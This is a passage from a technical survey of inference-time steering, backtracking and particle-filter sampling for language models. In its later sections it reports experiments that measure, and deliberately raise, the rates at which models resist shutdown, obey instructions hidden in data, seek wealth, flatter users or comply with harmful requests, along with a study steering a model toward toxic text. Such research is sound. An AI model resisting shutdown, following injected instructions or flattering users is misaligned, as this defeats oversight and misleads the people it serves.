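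The informativeness figures also need some caution. At a threshold of 0.9, FASB should rarely intervene, and truthfulness was close to the unsteered level (65.0 against 66.8), but informativeness was 84.4 instead of 99.5. It was also 84.4 when α was only 2. So the drop from 99.5 to 85.8 probably reflects some difference in how the team generated or scored the unsteered answers, as well as the steering. That difference may also explain why FASB without deletion scored below the unsteered model.

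FASB still trades off behaviour against quality, because it steers every token after the deletion. Raising α from 60 to 100 lifted truthfulness from 93.9 to 97.8 but cut informativeness from 85.8 to 18.5. Cheng and colleagues report no perplexity, repetition count or other measure of fluency, so it is unknown whether the prose stayed fluent at the better settings. They also report no running time, and the only overhead they give is the s extra tokens per deletion.

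### Deleting when a verifier rejects the text

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, published in February 2025, use deletion without steering. They add it to token-level rejection. A verifier judges whether some continuation of the unfinished text could still meet the condition, and the sampler has a quota of Q deletions:

1. Sample a token from the base model and append it.
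2. If the verifier accepts the text, or the quota has run out, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, delete the last B tokens and reduce the quota by one.
4. Write B new tokens, taking the model's likeliest token each time instead of sampling, and return to step 1.

The reason for deleting several tokens is that a text can be in trouble before it breaks any rule. Botta and colleagues trained a small transformer to write strings of 32 correctly matched brackets, then gave it openings with an unusual mix of bracket types. They collected cases in which it had made a mistake, cut each string just before the wrong bracket, and let the model try again. It succeeded only 33% of the time, although a correct continuation existed in every case. Deleting more of the string before the retry helped a lot:

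| Brackets deleted | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

This experiment makes deletion look more effective than it is, for two reasons. The team forced the deletion at places where it already knew the model would do badly. The original prompts were also 25 to 31 brackets long, so deleting eight brackets from a string of at most 32 always removed part of the prompt that had caused the model's errors. A sampler in ordinary use cannot change the user's prompt.

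The results with a trained verifier on 10,000 new openings were more modest. With up to four deletions of four brackets each, errors fell from 240 to 179 under a common sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens, and from 462 to 200 under plain sampling. The greedy rewriting in step 4 was essential under the first setting. When the sampler deleted the brackets and continued sampling without it, it made 246 errors, compared with 240 without any deletion.

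In a more realistic test, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for programming, wrote 800 test cases for a short Python function. The score was the share of the 800 that were correct and distinct.

| Method | Correct and distinct | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with tuned settings | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% | 122,933 |
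| Deletion, Q = 4 and B = 4 | 71.4% | 39,443 |

Deletion raised the score by about five points and generated 3% more tokens. Replacing the verifier with random numbers gave a score of 66.3%, so deleting tokens at arbitrary places does not help. A perfect verifier reached only 71.9%, which suggests that the trained verifier, a single linear layer on the model's activations, was already good enough for this task.

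Neither FASB nor this procedure samples from a defined target distribution. Both can produce more texts with the wanted property, but raising the quota doesn't bring the output closer to σ. In the toy model of weddings and engines, even a perfect yes/no verifier accepts "The engine", so half of the texts that end in "married" can still be "The engine married", as with masking. Success after that opening is possible but unlikely, so avoiding it requires a twist.

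### How small errors build up without deletion

The simplest way to use a twist ψ with a single text is one-step guidance, which chooses each next token x with probability proportional to p0(x | text so far) · ψ(text so far, x). With the ideal twist ψ*, this samples exactly from σ. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how one-step guidance fails when the twist is slightly wrong.

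In their example, the base model writes H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and the finished text must not contain c. Under σ, every letter is a or b with equal probability. The ideal twist for a text of h letters with no c is (2/3)^(H−h), the chance that none of the remaining letters is c. If the trained twist is right except that it overvalues every unfinished text ending in a by 10%, one-step guidance picks a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 52.4% instead of 50%.

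One such choice hardly matters. But the same small bias enters at every letter, and the total variation distance from σ grows with the length of the text:

| Length H | Expected number of a's | Under σ | Approximate distance from σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 104.8 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 1,047.6 | 1,000 | 0.71 |

The twist overestimates only while *a* is the last letter. Its value is right again as soon as a *b* follows, but one-step guidance can't use that value to change the earlier letter, which is already fixed. A particle filter corrects such errors through its weights, but when only a single text is generated, the only way to correct them is to delete and regenerate tokens.

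### A random walk that can go back

In October 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues proposed VGB, a sampler that treats generation as a random walk on a tree. The empty text is the root, every unfinished text branches into its one-token extensions, and the finished texts are the leaves. From a text s, the walk can move to a longer text or back to the one before it, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

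- adding token x: p0(x | s) · ψ(s, x)
- deleting the last token: ψ(s)

The walk can only add a token to an empty text and can only delete the last token of a finished one. For finished texts, ψ equals the true potential φ. In the version with a mathematical guarantee, the walk also stays where it is half the time so that its long-run behaviour settles. VGB generalises a walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

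Suppose that the toy model has a poor twist, which gives both openings the value 0.02 when the correct values are 0.0396 and 0.0004.

| Current text | Weight for deleting | Weight for adding "married" | Chance of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The couple | 0.02 | 0.0396 | 34% |
| The engine | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 98% |

Any other final word has weight zero. The twist doesn't help choose the opening, but the walk nearly always backtracks from "The engine" because "married" is an improbable next word. If the walk stops at the first finished text, that text is "The couple married" 97% of the time. One-step guidance with the same twist produces "The engine married" half the time.

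The remaining gap between 97% and σ's 99% comes from stopping the walk early. If the walk keeps going, the twist's errors no longer affect the odds between finished texts. If the link between each text and its predecessor has weight p0 · ψ, computed for the longer of the two, then the transition rule chooses among a text's links in proportion to their weights. Over a long run, the walk therefore visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link, whose weight p0 · φ is proportional to the text's probability under σ.

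Rohatgi and colleagues also bound how many steps this takes. If the twist is within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal at every unfinished text and the final potential is exact, the distribution of finished texts that the walk returns gets as close to σ as the user wishes after a number of steps of order H² · (1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Errors of 10% therefore increase the bound by less than half, whereas the same errors make one-step guidance less accurate. If the twist is accurate only on average over texts from σ, they guarantee only that VGB will not make most of the texts typical of σ much rarer than they should be, and the bound on the number of steps rises to order H⁵.

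### The price of wandering

The factor of H² arises because a perfect twist makes the weight for deleting equal to the total weight for adding, by the recursion for the ideal twist. The walk is therefore equally likely to go forwards or backwards, and takes H² moves on average to get from the empty text to a finished one. A 200-token text would take an average of 40,000 moves, about half of them deletions, whereas one-step guidance with a perfect twist needs only 200.

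A run of the length the theorem requires may also end on an unfinished text. Repeating the run until it ends on a finished one raises the total number of moves to order H³, though a variant that stays longer at finished texts brings it back to order H². Using sentences instead of tokens as steps would shorten the walk. For example, five sentences take 25 moves with a perfect twist. However, each addition requires generating a whole sentence, and finding a good one may take several attempts.

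In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues used the version that stops at the first finished text, which they acknowledge can bias the output. For models with large vocabularies, they sampled 32 candidate tokens at each move instead of checking every token. One test again used matched brackets, with an opening that the base model rarely completed correctly. Each method generated 3,000 completions, guided by a trained twist that had no access to the exact final check.

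| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| One-step guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB's outputs were highly accurate and varied, whereas choosing the best candidate at each token kept returning the same few strings. VGB took 393 steps, not far above the 17² = 289 that a perfect twist would need. Adding momentum, which makes the walk more likely to keep its current direction, cut the number of steps by four fifths. But in a separate test of how closely the output followed σ, VGB with momentum did no better than one-step guidance.

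That test compared the methods on 12 difficult openings and gave them the exact final check. VGB came closer to σ than one-step guidance on all 12. Whole-text rejection sampling, which is exact, took more steps than VGB on ten of them, but never more than about 2.3 times as many. The base model completed these openings correctly between 1% and 10% of the time. When the base model succeeds that often and the texts are this short, rejection sampling is a serious alternative to VGB, and it can generate its drafts in parallel.

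### Coherence compared with masking

The only direct evidence on prose in these papers comes from an experiment with a spelling constraint. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without the letter "e". The base model succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts, so σ is about 7.4 nats from the base model. They compared VGB with masking, which they call locally constrained decoding. One of the stories generated with masking misspells "hamburgers" as "hamburgars".

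The team did not train a twist for this task. It gave every unfinished text without an "e" the value a^(H−h), where a is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5 and H − h is the number of tokens still to come. The chance of deleting the last token then works out as

a / (a + Z_t)

where Z_t is the base model's total probability for the permitted next tokens. With a = 0.3, the walk deletes 30% of the time when 70% of the probability is on permitted tokens, and 94% of the time when only 2% is. It therefore backs out of openings that have no natural continuation without an "e", just where masking would force an unnatural word.

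GPT-4o-mini compared 1,000 pairs of stories and rated VGB's more coherent than those from masking across a broad range of values for a. A larger Qwen model also gave VGB's stories higher average log-probabilities. Both methods satisfied the rule every time, so the comparison holds the behaviour constant, which few tests of steering do. VGB's advantage in average log-probability was larger for longer texts, as the theory suggests, while GPT-4o-mini's preference for VGB grew from 8 to 16 tokens and then stayed about level.

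A preference for one method over another doesn't show that either produces good writing. The model was small, the texts were a sentence long, and the comparison did not include activation steering or a particle filter. A program can detect a forbidden letter immediately and without error, but it can't detect rudeness or dishonesty that reliably or quickly.

### Late detection and how much to delete

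If a detector flags a problem only several tokens after it began, a short deletion doesn't remove the cause. FASB's experiments are consistent with this. Raising the threshold β from 0.4 to 0.6 moved most detections past token 20, where deleting ten tokens no longer reaches the start of the answer, and truthfulness fell from 93.9 to 75.2. Some of that fall must also come from answers that never crossed the higher threshold.

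FASB's scores tended to rise as the number of deleted tokens, s, increased from 2 to 20. Deleting the whole answer so far as soon as the probes detected a deviation scored 81.6, compared with 80.6 for deleting ten tokens. Waiting for the complete answer before deciding whether to restart scored slightly higher, at 82.0, but roughly doubled the computation for each restarted answer. A full restart is a reasonable default for short answers like these, but it would discard far more good text in a long reply.

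The evidence that a deletion can be too long is weaker than it looks. Botta and colleagues compare CodeLlama's 71.4% with B = 4 to its 62.2% with B = 10, and suggest that regenerating more tokens gives the model more chances to go wrong. However, their full results list the 62.2% under a different sampling setting, where B = 4 scored 63.9%. That 1.7-point difference is well within the margin of error. The detector's delay is a better guide to how many tokens to delete. Anyone with a sample of failed texts can mark where each one first went wrong, count the tokens until the detector reacted, and choose a deletion long enough to cover most of those delays.

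VGB has no deletion length to choose, because it removes one token at a time and can continue back to the beginning. It can also use a late signal directly. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, σ contains 73% ones, and the twist lags one token behind. The twist gives both candidates the same score, so one-step guidance still writes ones half the time. VGB uses the delayed score when deciding whether to delete a token. It deletes a 0 about 65% of the time, compared with 41% for a 1.

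The detector must still be able to recognise an earlier mistake. On a coding task, VGB was more accurate than one-step guidance when its twist averaged the model's activations over all the generated tokens, but not when the twist read only the last token's activation. FASB's probes read only the current token and were trained on complete answers, so their predictions on unfinished text especially need checking.

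### Endless loops and text already on screen

A poorly designed backtracking rule can make the sampler delete and regenerate text forever. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, it will produce the same rejected passage after every deletion. Random sampling can also get stuck when almost every continuation of the text left after deletion is unacceptable. In the experiments on avoiding the letter "e", a version of masking that kept drawing new candidates at such dead ends once took 148,251 steps to generate a 16-token text.

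FASB prevents loops by allowing only one deletion, so the steered text isn't checked afterwards. In Botta and colleagues' procedure, the B new tokens replace the deleted ones without a check, so the text gains a token in every round and must eventually end. The quota limits the extra computation, but also what the method can repair. It had run out in all 225 of the remaining errors the team examined in the bracket task. VGB can backtrack from a dead end, but the version that stops at the first finished text has no fixed limit on its steps. A practical system needs a step limit and a fallback, such as returning an unsteered reply.

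Deletion also conflicts with interfaces that show a reply word by word. With FASB, a short delay solves this. If the deletion is ten tokens long, a token is safe once nine more have followed it without an alarm, so the interface can show each token nine tokens late. At 50 tokens per second, the delay is about 0.2 seconds. FASB deletes only once, so no delay is needed afterwards. The same approach works for Botta and colleagues' method, with B in place of s. VGB may delete any token until the walk ends, so the user has to wait for the whole reply. Showing the text sentence by sentence would shorten the wait, but VGB could then no longer go back and replace a poor opening, and its guarantee for the whole text would not apply.

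## Using a steered model inside a particle filter

Rejection sampling, particle filtering and backtracking all take a lot of compute when the base model rarely produces the behaviour, because they can only select from text that a model has already generated. Activation steering makes the behaviour common but damages the prose. A particle filter can combine the two approaches if the steered model generates the tokens and the importance weights correct for the steering, so that the target is still σ.

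### Deriving the weight

After t tokens, the partial texts in a twisted filter should follow a distribution proportional to p0 · ψ. Suppose that they did so one token ago, and that the steered model q then chose the next token s_t. The probability of the longer text is now proportional to

p0(s₁ … s_t₋₁) · ψ(s₁ … s_t₋₁) · q(s_t | s₁ … s_t₋₁)

but it should be proportional to p0(s₁ … s_t) · ψ(s₁ … s_t). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the factor that corrects the particle's weight:

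[p0(s_t | s₁ … s_t₋₁) / q(s_t | s₁ … s_t₋₁)] · [ψ(s₁ … s_t) / ψ(s₁ … s_t₋₁)]

At the last token, the true potential φ replaces ψ in the numerator. Multiplying the token weights over a whole text s cancels the twists and leaves a total weight proportional to p0(s) · φ(s)/q(s). The steered model generates s with probability q(s), so the weighted frequency of s is proportional to p0(s) · φ(s) for any steering vector or strength.

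*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* points out that the correction cannot restore a text that the proposal cannot generate, however many samples the filter draws. A steered softmax gives every token some probability, but common sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens can make some texts impossible to generate.

### A fluent and a garbled token

Suppose that a text must mention a wedding and so far reads "Last June they got". In this invented example, the next word is "married" with probability 0.04 and the ungrammatical "wedding" with probability 0.0001, and either one meets the requirement. Any other word leaves a 1% chance of a later mention. The ideal twist before this token is therefore 0.04 · 1 + 0.0001 · 1 + 0.9599 · 0.01 = 0.0497. We also assume that steering lowers the probabilities of all the other words by the same factor.

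| Next word | Base model p0 | Steered model q | p0/q | Change in twist | Weight factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "married" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 20.1 | 1.61 |
| "wedding" | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 20.1 | 0.01 |
| Any other | 0.9599 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The twist has the same value for "married" and "wedding", since both satisfy the condition. Their weights therefore differ only through the ratio p0/q, which is 160 times as large for "married". The steered model also proposes "married" 2.5 times as often, so the weighted odds are 400 to 1 in favor of "married", the same as under the base model.

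Steering still makes the search much easier. Ten particles from the base model would all miss "married" at this point about two thirds of the time, while ten from the steered model would all miss it about once in 1,000 runs. Steering also lowers the largest ratio of σ to the proposal from 20 to 1.6. This ratio is C_act when the base model writes the text.

### How the weights spread

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite a general result that the number of samples needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with KL(σ‖q). Steering helps as long as it lowers this divergence. In the toy model of couples and engines, it does so even at a strength that ruins the uncorrected text:

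| Odds of "married" multiplied by | Texts with "married" | Share of these that are "The engine married" | KL(σ‖q), nats | Effective share of particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no steering) | 2% | 1% | 3.9 | 2% |
| 100 | 42% | 5% | 0.9 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 44% | 0.6 | 51% |

The last column is the ESS divided by the number of particles, when that number is large and there is no resampling. With the strongest steering and only ten particles, a final draw by weight returns "The engine married" about 1.4% of the time.

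The toy model has only one steered word, but in a long text every steered token multiplies the weight by another random factor. Suppose these factors are independent and the logarithm of each is roughly normal with variance 0.1. After n tokens, the log weight has variance 0.1n. The effective share of particles is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. For a normal log weight with variance V, this ratio is e^(−V), so the effective share after n tokens is e^(−0.1n).

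| Steered tokens | Effective share | Particles needed for an ESS of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 74 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1,484 |
| 200 | e^(−20), or 0.000000002 | about 5 billion |

This is only an illustration, because it assumes a variance of 0.1 and treats the factors as normal and independent, which real factors are not. The relevant variance is that of the complete factor, since a good twist offsets much of the correction. In the example above, p0/q alone differs by a factor of 40 between "married" and the other words, but the complete factors differ by a factor of only 2.5. Even so, the exponential decline is a good reason not to steer a long reply throughout and correct it only at the end.

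Weaker steering helps more than proportionally because, in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the variance of log(p0/q) grows with the square of the strength when steering is weak. Halving the strength would then reduce a variance of 0.1 per token to 0.025 and raise the effective share after 200 tokens from e^(−20) to e^(−5), or 0.7%. That is still low, so limiting the number of steered tokens looks more promising.

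### Steering a prefix, then switching

If the steered model writes five tokens and the base model writes the rest, the ratio p0/q is exactly 1 from the sixth token on. The correction then keeps the effective share near 0.61, however long the reply is. Zhu and Zhu found that a steered prefix often preserves much of the behaviour, so this design is a natural choice.

However, the switch to the base model has to be complete. In Prefix Steering, later tokens still attend to the stored activations of the steered positions, so the model continues to differ from the base model, and the filter must keep correcting for the difference until the end. The filter can avoid this by discarding the steered activations after the fifth token and continuing from the base model's cache. Steering then affects the later text only through the opening words, which may weaken the behaviour.

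Frequent resampling is the other way to stop the spread from accumulating. At a variance of 0.1 per token, the ESS would fall to half the number of particles after about seven tokens, so a filter that resamples at that point would do so nearly 30 times in a 200-token reply. If there are few particles, that much resampling could soon leave them all with the same opening.

Resampling also needs an informative twist. If ψ has the same value for every unfinished text, the early weights depend only on p0/q. In the wedding example, "married" would get a weight of 0.08 and the other words 3.2, so the filter would delete the texts that steering had improved. If the twist is uninformative until the text is finished, it is better to weight only finished texts and keep the steered part short.

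### The second forward pass

Computing p0/q requires the probability of each chosen token under both models. The base model therefore has to process the same text without steering and keep its own activation cache. If the vector enters at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, the layers up to that point produce identical results in both passes. Suitable software could compute those results once and run only the upper half of the network twice.

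The base model also doesn't have to score each token immediately. If the filter compares texts only at the end of a sentence, the base model can process the whole sentence at once, as it would a prompt, which is faster than generating it. If generation switches completely to the base model after five tokens, the base model needs to score only those five separately.

Chan and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of the overhead. They combined two prompts for the same model, which also takes two passes per token. For JSON documents from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary generation took 0.33 seconds, generating a single text with the combined prompts took 1.93 seconds, and a filter with ten particles took 4.62 seconds. Two passes should only about double the time, so much of the increase from 0.33 to 1.93 seconds probably comes from the team's set-up, which ran the models and the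 sampling loop on separate graphics processors. Going from one particle to ten multiplied the time by only 2.4.

### Leaving out the correction

If the filter skips the second pass and selects among steered texts by their behaviour scores alone, its samples approach a different target, proportional to q(s) · φ(s), which is the steered model's own output reweighted by the potential. In the wedding example, "married" and "wedding" would get equal weights, and the ungrammatical "wedding" would follow "they got" 28% of the time instead of 0.2%. Adding particles would not help, because the filter would be sampling more accurately from the wrong distribution. The same applies to best-of-N with steered drafts.

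An experiment by Chan and colleagues shows how far uncorrected token choices can drift from a target defined over whole texts. They looked for completions that GPT-2 considers likely after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two sets of probabilities at each token favoured bland completions such as "a great guy", while multiplying the probabilities of whole texts favoured "Carl Sagan". They also scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for log probabilities from the whole-text method and 0.090 for those from the token-by-token method. Importance weights let a particle filter move from the token-by-token distribution to the whole-text one.

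A coherence score in the potential would remove some of the damage without a second pass. It can reject loops and broken grammar that a judge recognises, but it will not restore the base model's range of topics and phrasings. Another compromise is to raise p0/q to a power λ between 0 and 1. The target is then proportional to p0^λ · q^(1−λ) · φ, which lies between q · φ and p0 · φ. With λ = 0.5, the variance of the log correction falls to a quarter, but part of the steering's distortion remains.

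### Other proposals

Lew and colleagues recommend a proposal as close as possible to the target, but note that almost any heuristic can work if the weights correct for it. They compared two proposals for combining a pair of prompts. The first proposal used only one of the prompts, and the second used both. Both filters had the same target, but the one whose proposal used both prompts came closer to it.

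The base model is the simplest proposal. It needs no correction or second pass, and McCurdy and colleagues used it in all their grammar experiments. It works well when the behaviour is fairly common, but rare behaviours can require a lot of computation. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, sentences had to match a given grammatical structure. A filter with 20 particles and GPT-2-large as its own proposal raised the structure-matching score from 12 to 28 out of 100. A proposal that also used word statistics for each part of speech reached about 93 with six particles. Its sentences stayed likely under the base model but became repetitive, because the word statistics restricted the vocabulary. A steering vector that favours a short list of words could cause the same problem.

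*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shows that the base model can be a viable generator even for very rare events. The method keeps sampling from the base model but moves computation towards promising partial texts, so there is no need to build a special proposal.

A prompted model can be used instead of a steered one. Lew and colleagues suggest adding an instruction that describes the task, so that the filter only has to correct the remaining mistakes. This also takes a second pass, because the model must score the text without the instruction. Prompting may be the better choice where it already works, since Bas and Novak found prompted answers far more coherent than steered ones. Steering is more attractive for behaviours that instructions fail to produce. Users who are happy with the prompted model's style can instead make it the base model.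 This removes the need to score the text without the instruction, but fluency is then measured against the prompted model.

If the prompted model reasons before it answers, the correction becomes harder. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it, so the filter can only estimate the weight.

One-step guidance, which samples each token in proportion to p0 · ψ, can also serve as the proposal. Zhao and colleagues call it the twist-induced proposal and prove that it minimises the variance of the next weight factor. In the wedding example, it would choose "married" 80% of the time, "wedding" 0.2% and other words 19%, and every choice would have a weight factor of 1. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with toxic stories, this proposal made resampling unnecessary because the twist had already influenced which tokens were sampled.

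The optimal proposal requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. A trained network can provide these in one pass, but a language model acting as judge cannot. Steering is therefore most useful when someone has a steering vector and a way to score occasional checkpoints, but no trained twist. The proposal is also optimal for only one step, so if the twist poorly predicts how the text will continue, the proposal will favour the wrong tokens.

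### The closest experiment

No published experiment appears to have run a particle filter with an activation-steered proposal. The combination follows from theory, and its main ingredient, weighting samples from a steered model, has been tested on a different problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer. They sampled answers from a steered version of the model and weighted each complete answer by p0/q, without resampling.

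They used two techniques to keep the steered model close to the original. The first is the complete switch to the base model after a set number of tokens. The second mixes the two models at each token:

q_mix = (1 − a) · q + a · p0

Because q_mix is at least a · p0, the ratio p0/q_mix is at most 1/a. With a = 0.1, no single token can multiply the correction by more than 10. This keeps one ordinary word from dominating the weights when steering has made that word very unlikely.

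The team chose the steering strength, the switching point and the mixing weight together, by a method that would also suit a particle filter:

1. Generate answers with randomly chosen settings.
2. Keep the answers that show the behaviour, and weight each one by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the random mixture of settings.
3. Choose the settings under which these weighted answers are most likely.

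This approximately minimises KL(σ‖q), the divergence that determines how many samples are needed. The chosen settings gave the lowest estimation error on all five models tested. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but could increase the mismatch with the original model.

The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The team also measured sycophancy and hallucination in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. An answer counted only if a judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

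These results show that the correction can work over whole answers when steering is carefully limited. They are weaker evidence that it works for text generation, because Angell and colleagues used hundreds of samples per question, whereas a practical filter might have ten particles. They also did not rate the prose of answers drawn in proportion to their weights.

It is also unclear how much resampling would add. Chan and colleagues found that with ten particles and a well-matched proposal, accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between never resampling and resampling often. Most of the improvement came from weighting the particles. For a short steered prefix, weighting ten complete drafts might therefore work about as well as a full particle filter.

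### How to test the combination

A direct test could use open-ended questions and behaviours with base rates of about 50%, 2% and 0.1%. It would compare these methods, each with the same total computation, including the second pass and the scoring:

- fixed steering and a token-level gate, each at several strengths;
- best-of-N from the base model;
- a particle filter with the base model as proposal;
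- a particle filter with a steered proposal and the p0/q correction;
- the same steered filter without the correction;
- weighted selection among complete steered drafts, without resampling.

The steered filters should run at several steering strengths, with steering either throughout the reply or only for the first five tokens. All the filters should use the same potential and twist. A separate judge would score behaviour, coherence and relevance. The experiment would also measure repetition counts, diversity across replies and the lowest ESS in each run.

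Comparing the steered filter with and without the correction would show how much coherence the correction restores. Comparing it with the base-model filter would show whether steering reduces the number of particles needed by enough to offset the compute used by the second pass. For the behaviour with a 2% base rate, rejection sampling can supply exact samples from σ at about 50 drafts each, which would show how coherent the target is. If the theory holds in practice, the corrected texts should stay close to that level as steering grows stronger, until the ESS collapses. If the base-model filter produces the behaviour just as often with equal coherence and compute, the steered proposal is not worth the added complexity.

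## Choosing a method by coherence, cost and reliability

No published study appears to have compared steering, gating, best-of-N, particle filtering and backtracking on the same prompts with equal computation. Three papers from 2026 compare some of these methods directly, but only one includes activation steering.

### Selecting sentences instead of steering activations

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compare activation steering with their own method, Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG). FPCG selects among sentences that the unsteered model writes, without changing the model's activations. They tested it on reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

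The method relies on a probe that reads the activation at the end of a sentence and forecasts how likely the final answer is to show the behaviour. The probe is therefore a twist function. To train it, the team sampled ten responses to each of 100 prompts, cut every response after each sentence, and let the model finish each cut version at least ten times. The probe learned to predict the share of completions with the behaviour. Generation then repeats three steps:

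1. Write ten candidates for the next sentence.
2. Run the probe on each candidate.
3. Append the candidate with the highest forecast, or the lowest if the goal is to suppress the behaviour.

In 64–91% of cases, a linear probe correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur. A probe trained only on finished answers, the usual source of steering vectors, did much worse early in the reasoning.

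The table gives the percentage of responses with each behaviour when FPCG suppressed it, without steering, and when FPCG promoted it.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a small immediate reward | 5 / 46 / 89 | 4 / 26 / 77 | 10 / 24 / 60 | 3 / 18 / 69 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 / 43 / 81 | 5 / 13 / 39 | 6 / 8 / 25 | 4 / 13 / 32 |
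| Resisting shutdown | 23 / 47 / 78 | 33 / 50 / 70 | 35 / 52 / 63 | 20 / 41 / 70 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29 / 70 / 90 | 36 / 48 / 72 | 3 / 16 / 43 | 32 / 52 / 66 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 28 / 62 / 82 | 73 / 79 / 88 | 58 / 85 / 94 | 78 / 86 / 93 |
| Siding with a user who was in the wrong | 14 / 70 / 94 | 33 / 70 / 88 | 43 / 59 / 87 | 40 / 66 / 88 |

FPCG shifted the rate of every behaviour in both directions, but the rarest one, wealth seeking in gpt-oss-20b, rose only from 8% to 25%. Selecting among candidates has little effect when they all lead to the same outcome. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced both outcomes in ten unsteered responses.

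The team steered activations by adding a difference-of-means vector at every generated token. On the DeepSeek model, they chose the strongest setting that made less than an additional 10% of responses unreadable to the program that extracts the answer. Across 12 scenarios (six behaviours, each in two directions), activation steering raised perplexity in nine and FPCG in one. FPCG had a stronger effect than activation steering on immediate rewards, shutdown and hidden instructions, about the same effect on wealth seeking, and a slightly weaker one on harmful requests and siding with the user.

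Results on the other models were mixed. On Qwen3-14B, FPCG did better than activation steering for every behaviour except resisting shutdown. On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three behaviours and broke nearly all the output for the other three. Activation steering was usually stronger on QwQ-32B too, but had no effect on resisting shutdown, where FPCG worked.

The test probably somewhat disadvantaged activation steering. The smallest non-zero push was half the average length of an activation, so milder settings may have offered a better trade-off, and the team tried neither gates nor short prefixes. They report perplexity for only one model, and no judge rated the prose. FPCG also made some responses unreadable: 18% when it promoted wealth seeking in gpt-oss-20b, and 15% when it made the DeepSeek model side with the user.

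A more important omission is best-of-10, which generates about as many tokens as FPCG. It needs no forecast because a program or judge can check the finished answers directly. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of a wealth-seeking answer, best-of-10 would find one 57% of the time. The chance varies between prompts, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still exceed FPCG's 25%.

An FPCG run of 100 prompts on the DeepSeek model took 2 to 32 hours on a single A100 GPU, compared with 2 to 20 hours for activation steering. Labelling the sentences took another 6 to 24 hours per behaviour. Choosing between only two candidates gave a clear improvement, so some uses may not need ten.

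### Particle filters against best-of-N

*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) tests particle filters on MDLM, a small diffusion model that does not write from left to right. The filters steer the model towards toxic text, which it rarely produces by itself.

Their nested filter draws eight candidates for each particle's next state and scores them all. It keeps one with probability proportional to its score and uses the average score to set the particle's weight, because the average is less noisy than a single candidate's score. A "fully adapted" version computes the averages before resampling, so copies of a promising text can continue from different candidates. The table shows results with four particles.

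| Method | Toxic, by the classifier used for steering | Toxic, by a separate classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | – | 85.3 |
| Best-of-N | 2.2% | – | 55.5 |
| Plain particle filter | 25% | 19% | 49.0 |
| Nested filter | 39% | 31% | 42.3 |
| Fully adapted nested filter | 40% | 39% | 42.9 |

With the same number of diffusion-model passes, the plain filter produced toxic text more than ten times as often as best-of-N. Doubling the number of particles to eight raised the plain filter's rate to 57% and the nested filter's to 70%. The separate classifier usually gave lower rates, which suggests that some texts were rated toxic only because of quirks in the first classifier.

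The perplexities are hard to interpret because they may come from a separate experiment in which the team rewarded low perplexity. Best-of-N barely changed toxicity, so selecting for toxicity is unlikely to have cut perplexity from 85 to 55. The toxicity rates are good evidence of reliability, but the perplexities are weak evidence that the toxic texts were coherent.

The advantage over best-of-N may also be smaller in ordinary language models. A diffusion model can predict all the missing words at once, which gives the classifier a rough complete draft to score at every step. A left-to-right model needs rollouts or a trained twist instead. The comparison also leaves out classifier calls. The nested filter can make 6,400 of these with four particles, eight candidates per particle, four rough drafts per candidate and 50 steps.

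### When rejection beats resampling

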